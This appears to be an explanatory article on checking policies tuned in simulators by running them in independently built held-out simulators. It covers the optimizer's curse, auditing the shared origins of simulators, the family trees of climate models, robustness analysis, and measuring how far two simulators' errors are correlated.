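# Testing Simulation-Optimized Policies on Independently Built Held-Out Simulators

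## What a held-out simulator test is and what it can catch

A held-out simulator test checks a policy that a computer has tuned inside a simulation of the people the policy will affect. A policy here is a rule that maps what a decision-maker observes to an action, such as a tax schedule, a central bank's interest-rate rule, or a dialogue system's strategy for picking its next reply. The tester runs the finished policy in a second simulator, which another team built on other assumptions or in other code, and compares the results with those from the training simulator, where the policy was tuned. The second simulator counts as held-out only if nobody has used it to train, tune or select the policy.

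Researchers simulate tax policies because governments can seldom experiment with a tax code, and because experiments on whole populations raise ethical questions. Every simulator contains an agent model, which determines how the simulated people respond, and every agent model is wrong somewhere. A computer that tries enough policies tends to find some that score well because of these errors. A second simulator can expose this if it doesn't share the same errors.

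### Tuning a policy in a simulator

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, tuned income taxes in a small artificial economy where four or ten workers collect resources, trade them and build houses. A planner sets the marginal tax rate for each income bracket, and the program shares the revenue equally among the workers. Planner and workers both learn by reinforcement learning, a method that tries actions and shifts towards those that brought more reward. The loop runs as follows:

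1. The planner proposes tax rates.
2. The workers decide what to do and how hard to work, each seeking the highest utility after tax.
3. At the end of an episode (ten simulated tax years of 100 steps each) the program computes a welfare score, for instance the product of equality and productivity.
4. The optimizer adjusts the planner towards rates that scored well, the workers adjust to the new rates, and the loop starts again.

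Zheng and colleagues report that the method compares billions of economic designs. In one four-worker layout, the trained planner beat a standard formula from tax theory by 8% on one measure of welfare and by 12% on the trade-off between equality and productivity. Both gains were measured in the training simulator, and Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to any real economy.

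One reason for such caution is known in economics as the Lucas critique. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that people adapt their behaviour to the policy they live under, so a new policy changes how they behave. A model fitted to the old behaviour can then predict the new policy's effects wrongly, even if it forecasts well from one quarter to the next.

Zheng and colleagues argue that their framework escapes the critique because the simulated workers adapt as the taxes change. But this holds only within the options the simulator offers, which they acknowledge in a disclaimer fall short of the opportunities, costs and decisions that real people face. Older economic simulations have a cruder version of the problem, because a programmer writes the behaviour rules by hand and builds their own bias into them. Tilbury (2022), reviewing the field in *Reinforcement Learning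 for Economic Policy*, distinguishes whether a model's code does what its designers intended from whether the design matches reality. A failure of either kind leaves an error that an optimizer can exploit.

### Exploitation

In an invented example, a simulator lets workers choose their hours but not their occupation. An optimizer tries many tax schedules in this simulator, including one with a heavy surtax on welders. The simulated welders cut their hours a little but keep welding and pay the tax. Revenue rises and goes to poorer workers, which raises the welfare score. In the real world, many welders would take other jobs, the revenue would vanish, and shipyards would run short of labour. The optimizer keeps the surtax anyway because it selects the schedule with the highest simulated score, and the simulator leaves out job changes.

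Exploitation means raising a policy's simulated score through an error in the simulator rather than an effect that would occur in the world. In robotics, Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018) warn in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment* that any policy search method will exploit a simulator's flaws if doing so yields a "virtual" improvement.

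A little notation makes the mechanism exact. Write J(p) for the value that policy p would have in the world and J_A(p) for its average score in simulator A. The difference between them is A's error about that policy, e_A(p):

J_A(p) = J(p) + e_A(p)

The optimizer sees only the left-hand side. It can raise the score by finding a policy with a higher J or one with a higher e_A, and it has no means of telling which it has done. Let p_A be the policy with the highest score in A, and p* the policy that is truly best. Since p_A scored at least as well as p* in A,

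e_A(p_A) − e_A(p*) ≥ J(p*) − J(p_A) ≥ 0

So A overestimates the winning policy's value by at least as much as it overestimates the truly best policy's value, and the gap between the two errors is at least as large as the real value lost by choosing the winner.

Chance alone can produce some of this. If three options are all truly worth zero, and each is estimated with an unbiased random error whose standard deviation is one, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54. James Smith and Robert Winkler published these figures in 2006 and called the effect "the optimizer's curse". Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that the highest of several unbiased estimates never understates the chosen option's value on average. The overstatement shrinks as the true values of the options get further apart. Smith and Winkler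 (2007) reaffirmed this pattern when they corrected some of their other numbers. The overstatement also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated. Similar tax schedules share most of their errors, so a planner that compares billions of schedules does not draw billions of independent errors.

### Why new random seeds do not help

Most simulators draw random numbers, for example to set workers' skills or to decide who meets whom in the market, and a seed fixes the sequence of draws. Rerunning a tuned policy in the same simulator with seeds that weren't used in the optimization catches a policy that fits the accidents of particular runs, because its score will drop. But it doesn't catch e_A(p), which is an error in the average over all seeds. In the invented example, the welders stay put in every run, so a thousand new seeds would only give a more precise estimate of an incorrect average.

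Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove the corresponding point for statistical models that predict how people will respond to a treatment. They too write the estimated value of a policy as its true value plus the model's error, averaged over the actions that the policy chooses. In one of their examples, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily until the dose reaches 90% of the maximum, then falls to zero at the maximum. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over all doses, fits a straight line through the origin. The line fits well, with a mean squared error of about 3% of the square of the peak benefit. But it keeps rising, so the optimizer picks the maximum dose, where the model predicts 95% of the peak benefit and the true benefit is zero. Fresh data from the same source would give the same line and the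 same overestimate.

Researchers often evaluate a policy with the same model that produced it. Bastani and colleagues reviewed 55 papers published over ten years in *Management Science* that estimated a model, used it to optimize a decision, and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the reported improvement came from a model in the same family as the one used to optimize the decision, and in 35 it came from the same model.

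*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) connects the optimizer's curse with overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its data that new data will lack. The standard defence in machine learning is to fit the model on a training set, use a validation set to choose among versions of it, and score the chosen version on a test set used in neither step. By analogy, simulator A is the training set and a held-out simulator is the test set. A simulator used to choose between candidate policies is a validation set, so its score for the chosen policy is no longer an independent test. The analogy is imperfect because test data usually come from the world, while a held-out simulator is another model of it.

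### What a second simulator adds

Simulator B has an error of its own, so J_B(p) = J(p) + e_B(p). Two simulators may count welfare in different units or start from different levels, so the useful quantity is the gain over a baseline policy b, an existing or untrained policy that the tester runs in both. If A and B measure welfare on a common scale, subtracting the gain in B from the gain in A leaves

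[e_A(p) − e_A(b)] − [e_B(p) − e_B(b)]

The true gain cancels, leaving the difference between the two errors. The optimizer searched for policies with a large e_A, but it had no access to e_B and so could not search for policies that score too well in B. If the errors in B are unrelated to those in A, the part of the gain that came from e_A should disappear in B. The test cannot catch an error that both simulators share, because e_A and e_B then cancel too and the false gain also appears in B.

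Numbers for the welding example show both cases. The column of true values is one that no tester ever gets to see.

| Policy | True value | Score in A (workers keep their jobs) | Score in a B where workers change jobs | Score in a B where workers keep their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Modest reform | 104 | 105 | 103 | 105 |
| Surtax on welders | 97 | 112 | 98 | 111 |

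The optimizer chooses the surtax, which gains 12 points in simulator A but would lose 3 in the real world. In a held-out simulator where workers can change jobs, the surtax loses 2 points. In one that ties workers to their jobs, as A does, it gains 11, which appears to confirm the original result.

### Reading a poor result

If a policy does well in simulator A and badly in simulator B, it may have exploited flaws in A, B may be wrong, or the policy may have transferred poorly to B.

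The clearest case of exploitation comes from robotics. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies for a four-legged robot inside neural networks that predict the robot's next state. The recording used to train those networks contained no falls. In the networks' predictions, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. Singh then ran the same policies in a conventional physics model of the robot, and they fell in all 80 episodes. A broken physics model could also have produced that result, but a policy released by the robot system's original developers fell only once in 80 episodes there. This showed that walking was possible in the physics model and that a policy could be connected to it correctly. Singh built the physics model and also rebuilt the networks, so the two are not fully independent. That matters little here, because a mistake shared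 by both would have hidden the failure.

A poor score can also mean that B models something incorrectly that A models correctly. Suppose simulated workers can retrain in A but not in B, and the policy subsidises tuition. The subsidy may work in the world but score nothing in B because e_B(p) is large and negative, and a tester who relied on that score would reject a useful policy. The two scores cannot show which agent model is right about retraining, but records of what workers did after past subsidies might.

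The remaining explanation is a technical mismatch unrelated to behaviour. For example, a tax rule that expects annual incomes will put nearly everyone in the lowest bracket if the new simulator supplies monthly ones. Such faults also occur in published code. Singh found that the evaluation script released with the robot system fed each joint command to the simulator one step late. These faults are hard to separate from exploitation. Muratore and colleagues trained controllers to balance a ball on a plate in one physics engine and tested them in another, after matching the two as closely as they could. The learned controllers did worse in the second engine. A classical controller, calculated from the equations of motion, did well in both, so the task was still feasible. But the two engines process some parameters differently, including friction coefficients, so the comparison does not show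 how much of the loss came from exploitation and how much from the different treatment of friction.

### Reading a good result

A good score in B may mean that the gain is real, or that A and B share the error that produced it. Separate teams can easily make the same simplification if they learned the same theory or fitted their models to the same survey.

Bastani and colleagues show how convincing a shared error can look. They generated artificial records of refugees placed in 43 American locations, and arranged the data so that no way of assigning people to places could raise expected employment above what random assignment achieves. They fitted prediction models to 33,000 past placements and let the models choose locations for 1,000 new arrivals. The models promised gains of around 60% where the true gain was zero. Published studies of refugee matching, which judged their policies in much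 the same way, had reported 22% to 75%. (The experiment does not show that those real policies fail, and the team behind one of the studies has since produced estimates that do not depend on a predictive model.)

Bastani and colleagues also refitted the models on resampled versions of the data and used the new models to score the old placements. Refitted regression models repeated the false gain in full. Boosted decision trees showed a smaller but still large gain. A type of random forest removed most of the false gain, though the same method went badly wrong in other versions of the experiment. The new models shared a method and a data source with the first ones, so they were much less independent than a model built by a different team with a different theory would be. But Bastani and colleagues point out that an evaluation can remain biased whenever the errors of the model used to choose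 the policy correlate with the errors of the model used to evaluate it, even when the second model comes from a completely independent sample. A good score in B is therefore stronger evidence the less likely B is to repeat A's mistakes, and B may repeat them even if different people built it.

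## Choosing a held-out simulator that is independent enough

A held-out test needs two simulators whose errors are independent, meaning that learning that one is wrong about something doesn't make it more likely that the other is wrong about it too. Measuring errors requires records of what people actually did, so before the test a tester can usually compare only the simulators' origins (their authors, code, data and theory). Origins are a useful guide to whether errors are independent if the tester checks the ones that matter for the policy being tested.

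### What can differ between two simulators

The table runs roughly from the weakest kind of difference to the strongest.

| What differs | What the difference can expose | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | A policy fitted to the accidents of particular runs | Any error in the average over all runs |
| Parameter values, such as how strongly hours respond to pay | A gain that needs one exact value | A response that the equations leave out |
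| Behavioural rules, such as whether workers can change jobs | A gain that comes from the old rule | Errors in the remaining rules, the code and the data |
| Code base | Bugs | A false theory that both teams programmed correctly |
| Calibration data | A gain that comes from a quirk of one survey or period | A false theory, or a gap common to both data sets |
| Theory of behaviour | A gain that exists only if people decide in the way the old theory supposes | Bugs in reused code, and options that both theories omit |
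| Team | Choices that nobody wrote down, such as defaults and omissions | The habits of a whole profession |

Testing a policy on new seeds takes little work and is worth doing first. LeBaron and Winker, whose work Tilbury reviews, warned that repeated runs of almost the same economic simulation can lead to significantly different policy advice. If a gain appears with some seeds but not others, the tester can reject it without a second simulator.

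Changing parameter values goes further, but only within the original equations. In the welding example, a tester could double the strength with which hours respond to pay. The simulated welders would cut their hours more, and the surtax would raise less money. But no value of that parameter would let a welder become a plumber. A programmer could add a rule to the original code that lets welders change trades, but someone would first have to suspect that the rule was missing.

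Rewriting the code and changing the theory expose different faults. Suppose a bug in simulator A pays every tax refund twice, and the optimizer finds a schedule that generates many refunds. If a second team programs the same theory from its published equations, its simulator will probably pay each refund once, and the gain will vanish. Adding a new theory of how people choose their hours to the old code would leave the double refund in place. But if the code is correct and the theory is false, only a new theory can expose the false gain. A tester who mainly fears bugs should therefore prefer new code on the old theory, even though the table ranks a new theory higher.

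Two teams are also more likely to arrive independently at some theories than at others. John Holland and John Miller, early advocates of simulated agents that adapt, remarked in a passage Tilbury quotes that people can be fully rational in only one way but less than rational in many. Teams that assume perfect rationality may therefore write much the same agent model without any contact, while teams that program rules of thumb will probably write different models, though neither is necessarily right.

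A new team comes last in the table because it tends to change things that nobody thought to list. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) argue in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* that scientists with different background knowledge and modelling skills are more likely to try different simplifying assumptions. This advantage shrinks if the new team starts from a copy of the old team's code.

### Auditing origins

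An audit of origins looks for what two simulators have in common before anyone runs the policy in the held-out one. It has four steps:

1. For each simulator, list its ancestors (earlier programs whose code or equations it took over), software libraries, data sets, authors, theory of behaviour and target statistics. Target statistics are the real-world figures that the builders adjusted the simulator to reproduce.
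2. Mark every item that appears on both lists, including items that both simulators inherited from a common ancestor.
3. Write out how the policy produces its gain in the training simulator, from the change in the rule to people's responses and then to the score.
4. For each shared item, ask whether the gain would survive if that item were wrong. If the answer isn't obvious, alter the item in the training simulator and rerun the policy.

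Suppose a university group builds a tax simulator, Alder, and uses it to tune a tax schedule. The tuned schedule raises the rate on incomes above 150,000 and, in Alder, scores 10 welfare points higher than the existing schedule. The group wants to use Birch, a tax simulator built by a finance ministry, as the held-out simulator.

| Item | Alder | Birch | Shared? | Could the 10 points depend on it? |
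|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | None | An old pensions model | No | No |
| Libraries | A common random-number library | The same library | Yes | Hardly, since another library gives the same gain |
| Data | A household survey of wages and hours | The same survey | Yes | Yes, since the survey omits company profits |
| Authors | Four economists | Six officials, one of them a former student of Alder's lead author | Partly | Perhaps, if they imagine the same options for taxpayers |
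| Theory | Workers learn by trial and error | Workers maximise utility by formula | No | No |
| Target statistics | Average hours, income inequality | Average hours, tax revenue | Partly | Little, since top earners barely affect average hours |

Most rows look reassuring, but the survey is a problem. Because it omits company profits, neither team gave top earners the option of paying themselves through a company, where the new rate wouldn't apply. When the tester edits Alder so that top earners can move half of their pay into a company, the gain falls from 10 points to 1. The other nine points depend on an omission that Birch shares, so a good score in Birch would be weak evidence for those nine.

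A simulator with less independent origins might provide a better test than Birch. Suppose a student copies Alder's code, refits it to tax returns that include company profits, and lets top earners shift their income. The copy shares most of its origins with Alder but differs in the part of the model that produces the policy's gain. It would repeat Alder's bugs, so Birch is still useful for catching those. Birch may also be the better choice for a different policy, such as a wage subsidy for low earners, because few low earners own companies, and Alder and Birch use different theories of how low earners choose their hours.

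### Family trees of climate models

Climate scientists have traced the shared origins of their models in detail. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), research centres run the same experiments on their own models, and analysts often average the results as if each model were an independent estimate. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019) counts about 50 comprehensive climate models. Many of them share a substantial part of their code because they descend from a few models written in the 1960s and 1970s.

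Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped climate models by how similarly temperature or rainfall varied over space and time in their control simulations. Models from the same institution had similar output, as did models with versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model. In a 2013 paper with the same main title, Knutti and colleagues found that most models in the next generation, CMIP5, were strongly tied to their predecessors, and that some also shared ideas and code with other models.

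*Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) traces the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, mainly using published literature and modelling centres' websites. It groups them into 14 families by their oldest ancestor, focusing mostly on the code for atmospheric physics. Kuma (2023), which presents the final version of the work, counts 12 families. The three largest families supplied about 70% of the model runs in CMIP6, up from 52% in CMIP5. Families with public or widely licensed code have many more descendants than those with private code, so a family's size is a poor guide to its quality.

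This shared ancestry affected the averages. Climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, was 0.47°C higher in CMIP6 than in CMIP5 when every run counted equally. Kuma and colleagues gave each oldest ancestor the same weight and divided that weight among its descendants, which cut the difference to 0.06°C. But the same weighting increased the difference in how much extra heat doubled carbon dioxide traps, from 114 to 186 milliwatts per square metre.

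Kuma and colleagues also tried treating each institution as one independent source. They measured how much the two generations differed in six feedbacks, which are processes that amplify or dampen warming. Weighting by ancestry reduced the typical difference from 67 to 37 milliwatts per square metre per degree, while weighting institutions equally raised it to 92. A small difference between generations doesn't prove that either is accurate, but the result suggests that counting institutions is a poor substitute for tracing code.

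*Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which Julien Boé counted the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea-ice components that climate models had in common. Even one identical component made two models' results measurably more alike, and no type of component mattered more than the others. Boé had to guess from version numbers whether two components were the same, which shows how hard such audits are when the source code isn't public.

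Models with a common ancestor can still behave differently. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian climate service, explains that builders tune each shared component to work with the rest of their own model. Kuma and colleagues found that six CMIP6 models descended from a British Hadley Centre model had very similar feedbacks, but that climate sensitivity varied widely within the two largest families.

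Researchers have also used audits to select models. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models* (2017) starts with 216 runs of 37 models and allows only one model per centre and, where possible, one per major component. This rule excluded two models from GFDL, an American laboratory, because models from a Chinese centre used the same ocean component. The Pacific consortium chose 16 models partly by ancestry. They cover 10 of the 14 families, but half come from the two largest.

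Abramowitz and colleagues explain why nobody can classify two models as simply dependent or independent. In statistics, events A and B are independent if P(A|B) = P(A), meaning that learning that B occurred doesn't change the probability of A. Good climate models can't be independent in this sense, because they should all resemble the real climate and therefore each other. Independence is desirable only where observations don't establish how a process works. Two models that share the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, need not count as dependent. Likewise, two tax simulators can use the same statutory tax brackets without harm.

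Whether two models are independent enough also depends on the question being tested. Researchers had found patterns across the CMIP5 models that link climate sensitivity to measurable features of today's climate, and wanted to check them in CMIP6. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) warns that CMIP6 isn't a fully independent test if centres kept much of their old code, but adds that many of the cloud schemes were new. The new schemes matter for this check because, as Kuma and colleagues note, differences in how clouds respond to warming account for most of the spread in climate sensitivity.

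### Whether agreement between models is evidence

Philosophers have debated for decades whether agreement between imperfect models supports a conclusion. In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins recommended studying a problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify the rest differently. If the models give similar results, those results probably don't come from the simplifications.

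Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates the idea with predators and prey. In the simplest model, the ratio of average predator numbers to average prey numbers is

rb/m

where r is the growth rate of the prey, b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and m is the death rate of the predators. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m. The ratio falls, so prey become relatively more common. If the environment can support only K prey, and a is the rate at which predators capture them, the ratio becomes

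r(abK − m)/(aKm)

The pesticide still lowers it when the assumptions change to include the limit K, but the endless regular cycles that the simplest model predicts disappear.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that relying on agreement among models amounts to confirming a claim without data. As Weisberg explains their argument, agreement guarantees a true conclusion only if the modeller knows that at least one of the models is true. If all the models are false, they can all imply the same falsehood. The objection applies to held-out tests because every simulator of human behaviour is false in some respect.

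Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that observation plays a part, first in choosing the core model and later in testing its predictions. Weisberg accepts that Orzack and Sober's logic is valid for an arbitrary set of models, but argues that modellers want a conditional conclusion, that the result follows if a certain causal structure is present and nothing interferes. Whether the structure is present in the world is a separate question, best settled by data, although a sufficiently varied set of models can help. On this view, a good score in both Alder and Birch supports the claim that, if top earners can't move their pay into companies, the new tax schedule raises welfare. That claim may well be true, but it is of little use to a government whose top earners can move their pay this way.

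Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova raised a different objection in 2011, that models are rarely independent in the way the argument requires. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply by distinguishing substantial assumptions, which describe the causes that a model is about, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. Two tractability assumptions are independent if there is no prior reason to think that they distort the result in the same way. For example, some models of where firms locate assume that transport costs rise linearly with distance, while others assume that a fraction of the goods melts in transit, like an iceberg. Both assumptions realistically make costs rise with distance, but their unrealistic details differ. If firms cluster under both, the clustering probably doesn't depend on those details.

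Kuorikoski and colleagues acknowledge limits to this defence. They say robustness analysis makes sense only if the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic, and that a couple of variations from one standard toolbox don't provide independent evidence. They also partly share the worry that results may be robust only because everyone in a field uses the same framework.

*The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) challenges the argument in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, a person has good reason to believe them, because the person's weight causes the readings and the scales are unlikely to have the same fault. But the truth of a prediction doesn't cause a model to produce it. The argument also requires that, once we know a result is true, learning that one model yields it shouldn't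 change how strongly we expect another to yield it. Harris points out that it should if the models share a core assumption. The proof behind the argument also assumes that unreliable sources err at random, but models can all err in the same direction.

Wendy Parker examined several arguments for trusting results that models agree on, and concluded that today's climate models don't meet the conditions those arguments require, though other kinds of model might. Dethier describes this sort of scepticism as the apparent consensus about predictions of future climate and mostly agrees with Parker, but makes an exception for hypotheses that exclude one another. If this exception holds, agreement between simulators about which of two tax schedules is better may be stronger evidence than agreement that the gain lies somewhere in a broad range.

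### When an optimizer chose the policy

In these debates, a scientist picks a result because it is interesting and then asks which models produce it, whereas an optimizer picks a policy because it scores well on simulator A. Because the policy was selected for that score, the score adds little evidence that the gain is real. If the policy also scores well on B, the tester has roughly one piece of evidence for the gain rather than two.

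Optimization also enlarges the shared errors of the chosen policy. Split each simulator's error into a shared part s and a private part u:

e_A(p) = s(p) + u_A(p)

e_B(p) = s(p) + u_B(p)

The optimizer searches for policies with high J + s + u_A, where J is the true value, s is the error that A and B share, and u_A is A's private error. Suppose, for simplicity, that these terms vary independently across policies, with normal distributions centred on the baseline's values and variances of 1, 1 and 2. On average, the winning policy's gain in A then divides in proportion to those variances. Of a 12-point gain, 3 points are real, 3 come from the shared error and 6 come from A's private error. If B's private error is unrelated to the other terms, B will show a gain of about 6 points, half of which are false. A third simulator with the same shared error would also show about 6, so its agreement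 with B would not help separate the real points from the false ones.

A held-out test is stronger than ordinary robustness analysis in one respect. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova worried that modellers select false assumptions that yield the result they want. Kuorikoski and colleagues expect rival scientists to counteract this, because rivals have an incentive to show that a result is fragile. If the held-out simulator existed before the optimizer ran and nobody has adjusted it since, its builders can't have chosen its assumptions to suit the policy.

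A held-out test doesn't need the strict independence that Harris shows to be unattainable. It only needs B to be much less likely to give a good score when the gain is false than when it is real. Alder and Birch can both assume that people like money and still differ enough, as long as the false gain doesn't depend on something they share.

### Independence against quality

The easiest way to get a very different simulator is to build a bad one. Suppose workers in B choose their hours at random. B then shares no theory of labour supply with A, and a wage subsidy meant to encourage people to work more will not increase their hours in B. This failure is not evidence against the subsidy, because even one that works in the real world would fail in B.

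Climate researchers have described risks both in ignoring dependence between models and in correcting for it. Abramowitz and colleagues cite work by Nadja Herger and others in which choosing models by performance, without regard to dependence, could produce a worse average than choosing them at random. Kuma and colleagues warn that weighting models by how much they differ can give outliers too much influence, and that weighting by ancestry can penalise a model whose builders started from an existing one because it was good.

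A close match to historical data is weak evidence that a simulator is accurate. Builders can tune a simulator until its errors cancel out over the period they fit, and Kuma and colleagues note that a climate model that is accurate about the present may not be accurate about how the climate changes. For a tax simulator, a better check is whether it reproduces people's response to a past reform that its builders didn't use for tuning. The reform should affect the same kind of behavior as the new policy, because a simulator that correctly predicts how many hours people work after a rate cut may still be wrong about how many of them set up companies.

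The tester can also run a policy known to work, as Singh did with the walking robots. If a held-out tax simulator scores a reform poorly even though it succeeded in practice, a poor score for a new policy of the same kind is weak evidence against that policy.

Some differences between simulators also add little to the test. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that two radically different representations of a process may produce the same output because the rest of the model is insensitive to that process. A tax simulator might contain an elaborate new theory of job search, but if every simulated worker finds a job within a week, the theory will hardly affect the score. The tester can check for this by changing the new part and seeing whether the policy's gain changes.

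### A standard for "independent enough"

A simulator can be independent enough for one policy and not for another, so the standard has to refer to the mechanism that produces the gain. A held-out simulator is independent enough for a given policy if it meets these conditions:

- The tester can describe the mechanism that produces the gain in the training simulator, and has checked the description by switching parts of that mechanism off.
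- The held-out simulator includes the responses that could undo the gain in the real world, such as changing jobs or moving income into a company.
- The two simulators have nothing in common that the gain depends on, apart from items that outside evidence supports.
- The held-out simulator can register a real gain from the same mechanism, as shown by a past reform or a policy that is known to work.

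The first three conditions make a good score unlikely if the gain is false, and the last makes a good score likely if the gain is real. If a good score has an 80% chance when the gain is real and a 10% chance when it is false, getting one multiplies the odds that the gain is real by eight. For a near-copy of the training simulator, the chances might be 95% and 90%, so a good score would barely change the odds. For the simulator with random hours, both chances might be 10%, so neither a good nor a poor score would change the odds.

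Birch fails this standard for the tax on top earners because, like Alder, it omits income shifting. The student's copy could meet the standard for income shifting if it also reproduces what top earners did after an earlier tax rise. But the copy may have inherited bugs from Alder, so a tester who suspects one would also need Birch or another simulator with separate code.

Sometimes nobody can describe the mechanism behind a policy's gain, for instance because the policy is a large neural network and switching off single parts of the simulator gives no clear answer. The tester then has to judge independence by the simulators' origins, and choose competent ones that differ from the training simulator in as many rows of the audit as possible. A good score is weaker evidence here, because the gain may depend on something the simulators still share.

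## Measuring how far simulators share their errors

An audit of two simulators' origins can reveal a survey or a piece of code they share, but not the same mistake made independently by both teams. To find such mistakes, a tester has to run both simulators on cases with known outcomes and check whether they are wrong on the same ones.

### Correlating errors on known outcomes

The procedure has four steps:

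1. Collect past policy changes or field experiments whose effects researchers have measured. Drop any that the builders of either simulator used for tuning.
2. Start each simulator from the conditions before the change, introduce the change, let the simulated people adjust, and record the predicted effect.
3. Subtract the measured effect from each prediction, keeping the sign.
4. Average each simulator's errors, then compute the correlation between the two lists of errors.

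The correlation, r, is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 if the errors rise and fall exactly together, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they move in exactly opposite directions. The table shows the procedure applied to the invented tax simulators Alder and Birch, with six invented reforms. The figures are percentage changes in tax revenue.

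| Past reform | Measured effect | Alder's prediction | Birch's prediction | Alder's error | Birch's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher top rate | +2 | +5 | +5 | +3 | +3 |
| Lower top rate | −3 | −2 | −4 | +1 | −1 |
| New wage subsidy | −4 | −5 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| Higher payroll tax | +4 | +6 | +5 | +2 | +1 |
| Larger tax-free allowance | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher tax on dividends | +1 | +2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |

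Each list of errors has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1, so r = 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5.

The average errors also matter, and r does not reflect them because its calculation subtracts each list's average first. Alder and Birch, for example, both overestimate revenue by 1 point on average. Two simulators that overestimated the revenue from every reform by about 5 points could have an r of zero and still share a large error.

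Single rows can also be more informative than the overall figure. Both simulators overestimated the revenue from a higher top rate by 3 points. A new tax on top earners would set off the same responses as that reform, so the row is a warning even if r across all six reforms is modest. With enough cases, the tester can compute r separately for each kind of response.

Errors in the measured effects inflate r. If researchers overstated the true effect of a reform by 1 point, both simulators' errors come out 1 point too low, which looks like a shared mistake. A tester who knows the variance of the measurement errors can subtract it from the covariance and from both variances, provided the measurement errors are unrelated to the simulators' own. In the example, subtracting a measurement-error variance of 0.5 would lower r from 0.5 to 0.33.

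### When few outcomes are known

Six reforms are far too few to estimate r. By the usual approximation, an r of 0.5 from six cases has a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.93. With 50 cases the interval would run from 0.26 to 0.68, but few governments have 50 comparable reforms on record. Splitting each reform by region or income group adds rows but little information, since a simulator's error on a reform in one region will probably recur in others.

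Policies with unknown outcomes can supply part of the answer. The difference between two simulators' scores for the same policy is e_A − e_B, whatever the true value. If both simulators' errors have variance σ², the variance of this difference, d, equals 2σ²(1 − r), so

r = 1 − d/(2σ²)

A tester can estimate d from hundreds of untried policies and needs known outcomes only to estimate σ². If two simulators agree closely on the untried policies but both miss the few known outcomes by wide and varying margins, r must be high. The estimate of σ² is the weak point, because simulators may make smaller errors on past reforms than on new kinds of policy.

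Small experiments are more plentiful than national reforms, and published psychology experiments can serve as known outcomes for testing language models that play the simulated people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects across dozens of experiments, but only 46% to 63% of interaction effects, where the effect of one factor depends on another. A policy that treats groups differently relies on interactions, so a tester should choose experiments that measured them. Published results may also be in a model's training data, which would make its errors look smaller than they are.

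Logical contradictions can reveal some shared errors without known outcomes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave pairs of language models two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. The share of statement pairs on which both models accept both statements is therefore a lower bound on how often they accept the same falsehood. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 statement pairs, and in 6 of those they both also accept the true one. The check reveals those 6 shared errors. It misses the other 4 because at least one model's answers are consistent, so the answers alone don't prove that both models are wrong.

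A tester could put similar pairs of questions to simulated taxpayers, asking in separate runs whether they would work more after a reform and whether they would work the same or less. If simulators often contradict themselves on the same pairs, that suggests they share errors, but simulators that rarely do so could still share many. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written answers and corrected for a tendency to say yes, the check recovered 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data set. It recovers almost none when models answer such pairs consistently, as most tax simulators always do.

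### How often a second simulator exposes an error

A tester may only want to know whether each simulator gets a yes/no question right, such as whether a reform raises revenue. Let A err with probability p1 and B with probability p2. Record each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0. A variable of this kind has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The covariance of the two records is the probability that both err minus p1p2, and by the definition of r it is also r times the product of the standard deviations. Setting the two equal gives

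P(both err) = p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The total can't exceed the smaller of p1 and p2, whatever the correlation. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. Independent errors would then coincide in 0.5% of cases, and the maximum is 5%.

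Now let both simulators err with the same probability p. Dividing the joint probability by p gives the chance that B errs when A has erred, p + r(1 − p). Since the question has only two answers, B contradicts A's mistake whenever B is right, so the chance that B exposes an error A made is

1 − p − r(1 − p) = (1 − r)(1 − p)

At p = 0.1, B exposes 90% of A's errors if r = 0, about 58% if r = 0.36, and 9% if r = 0.9.

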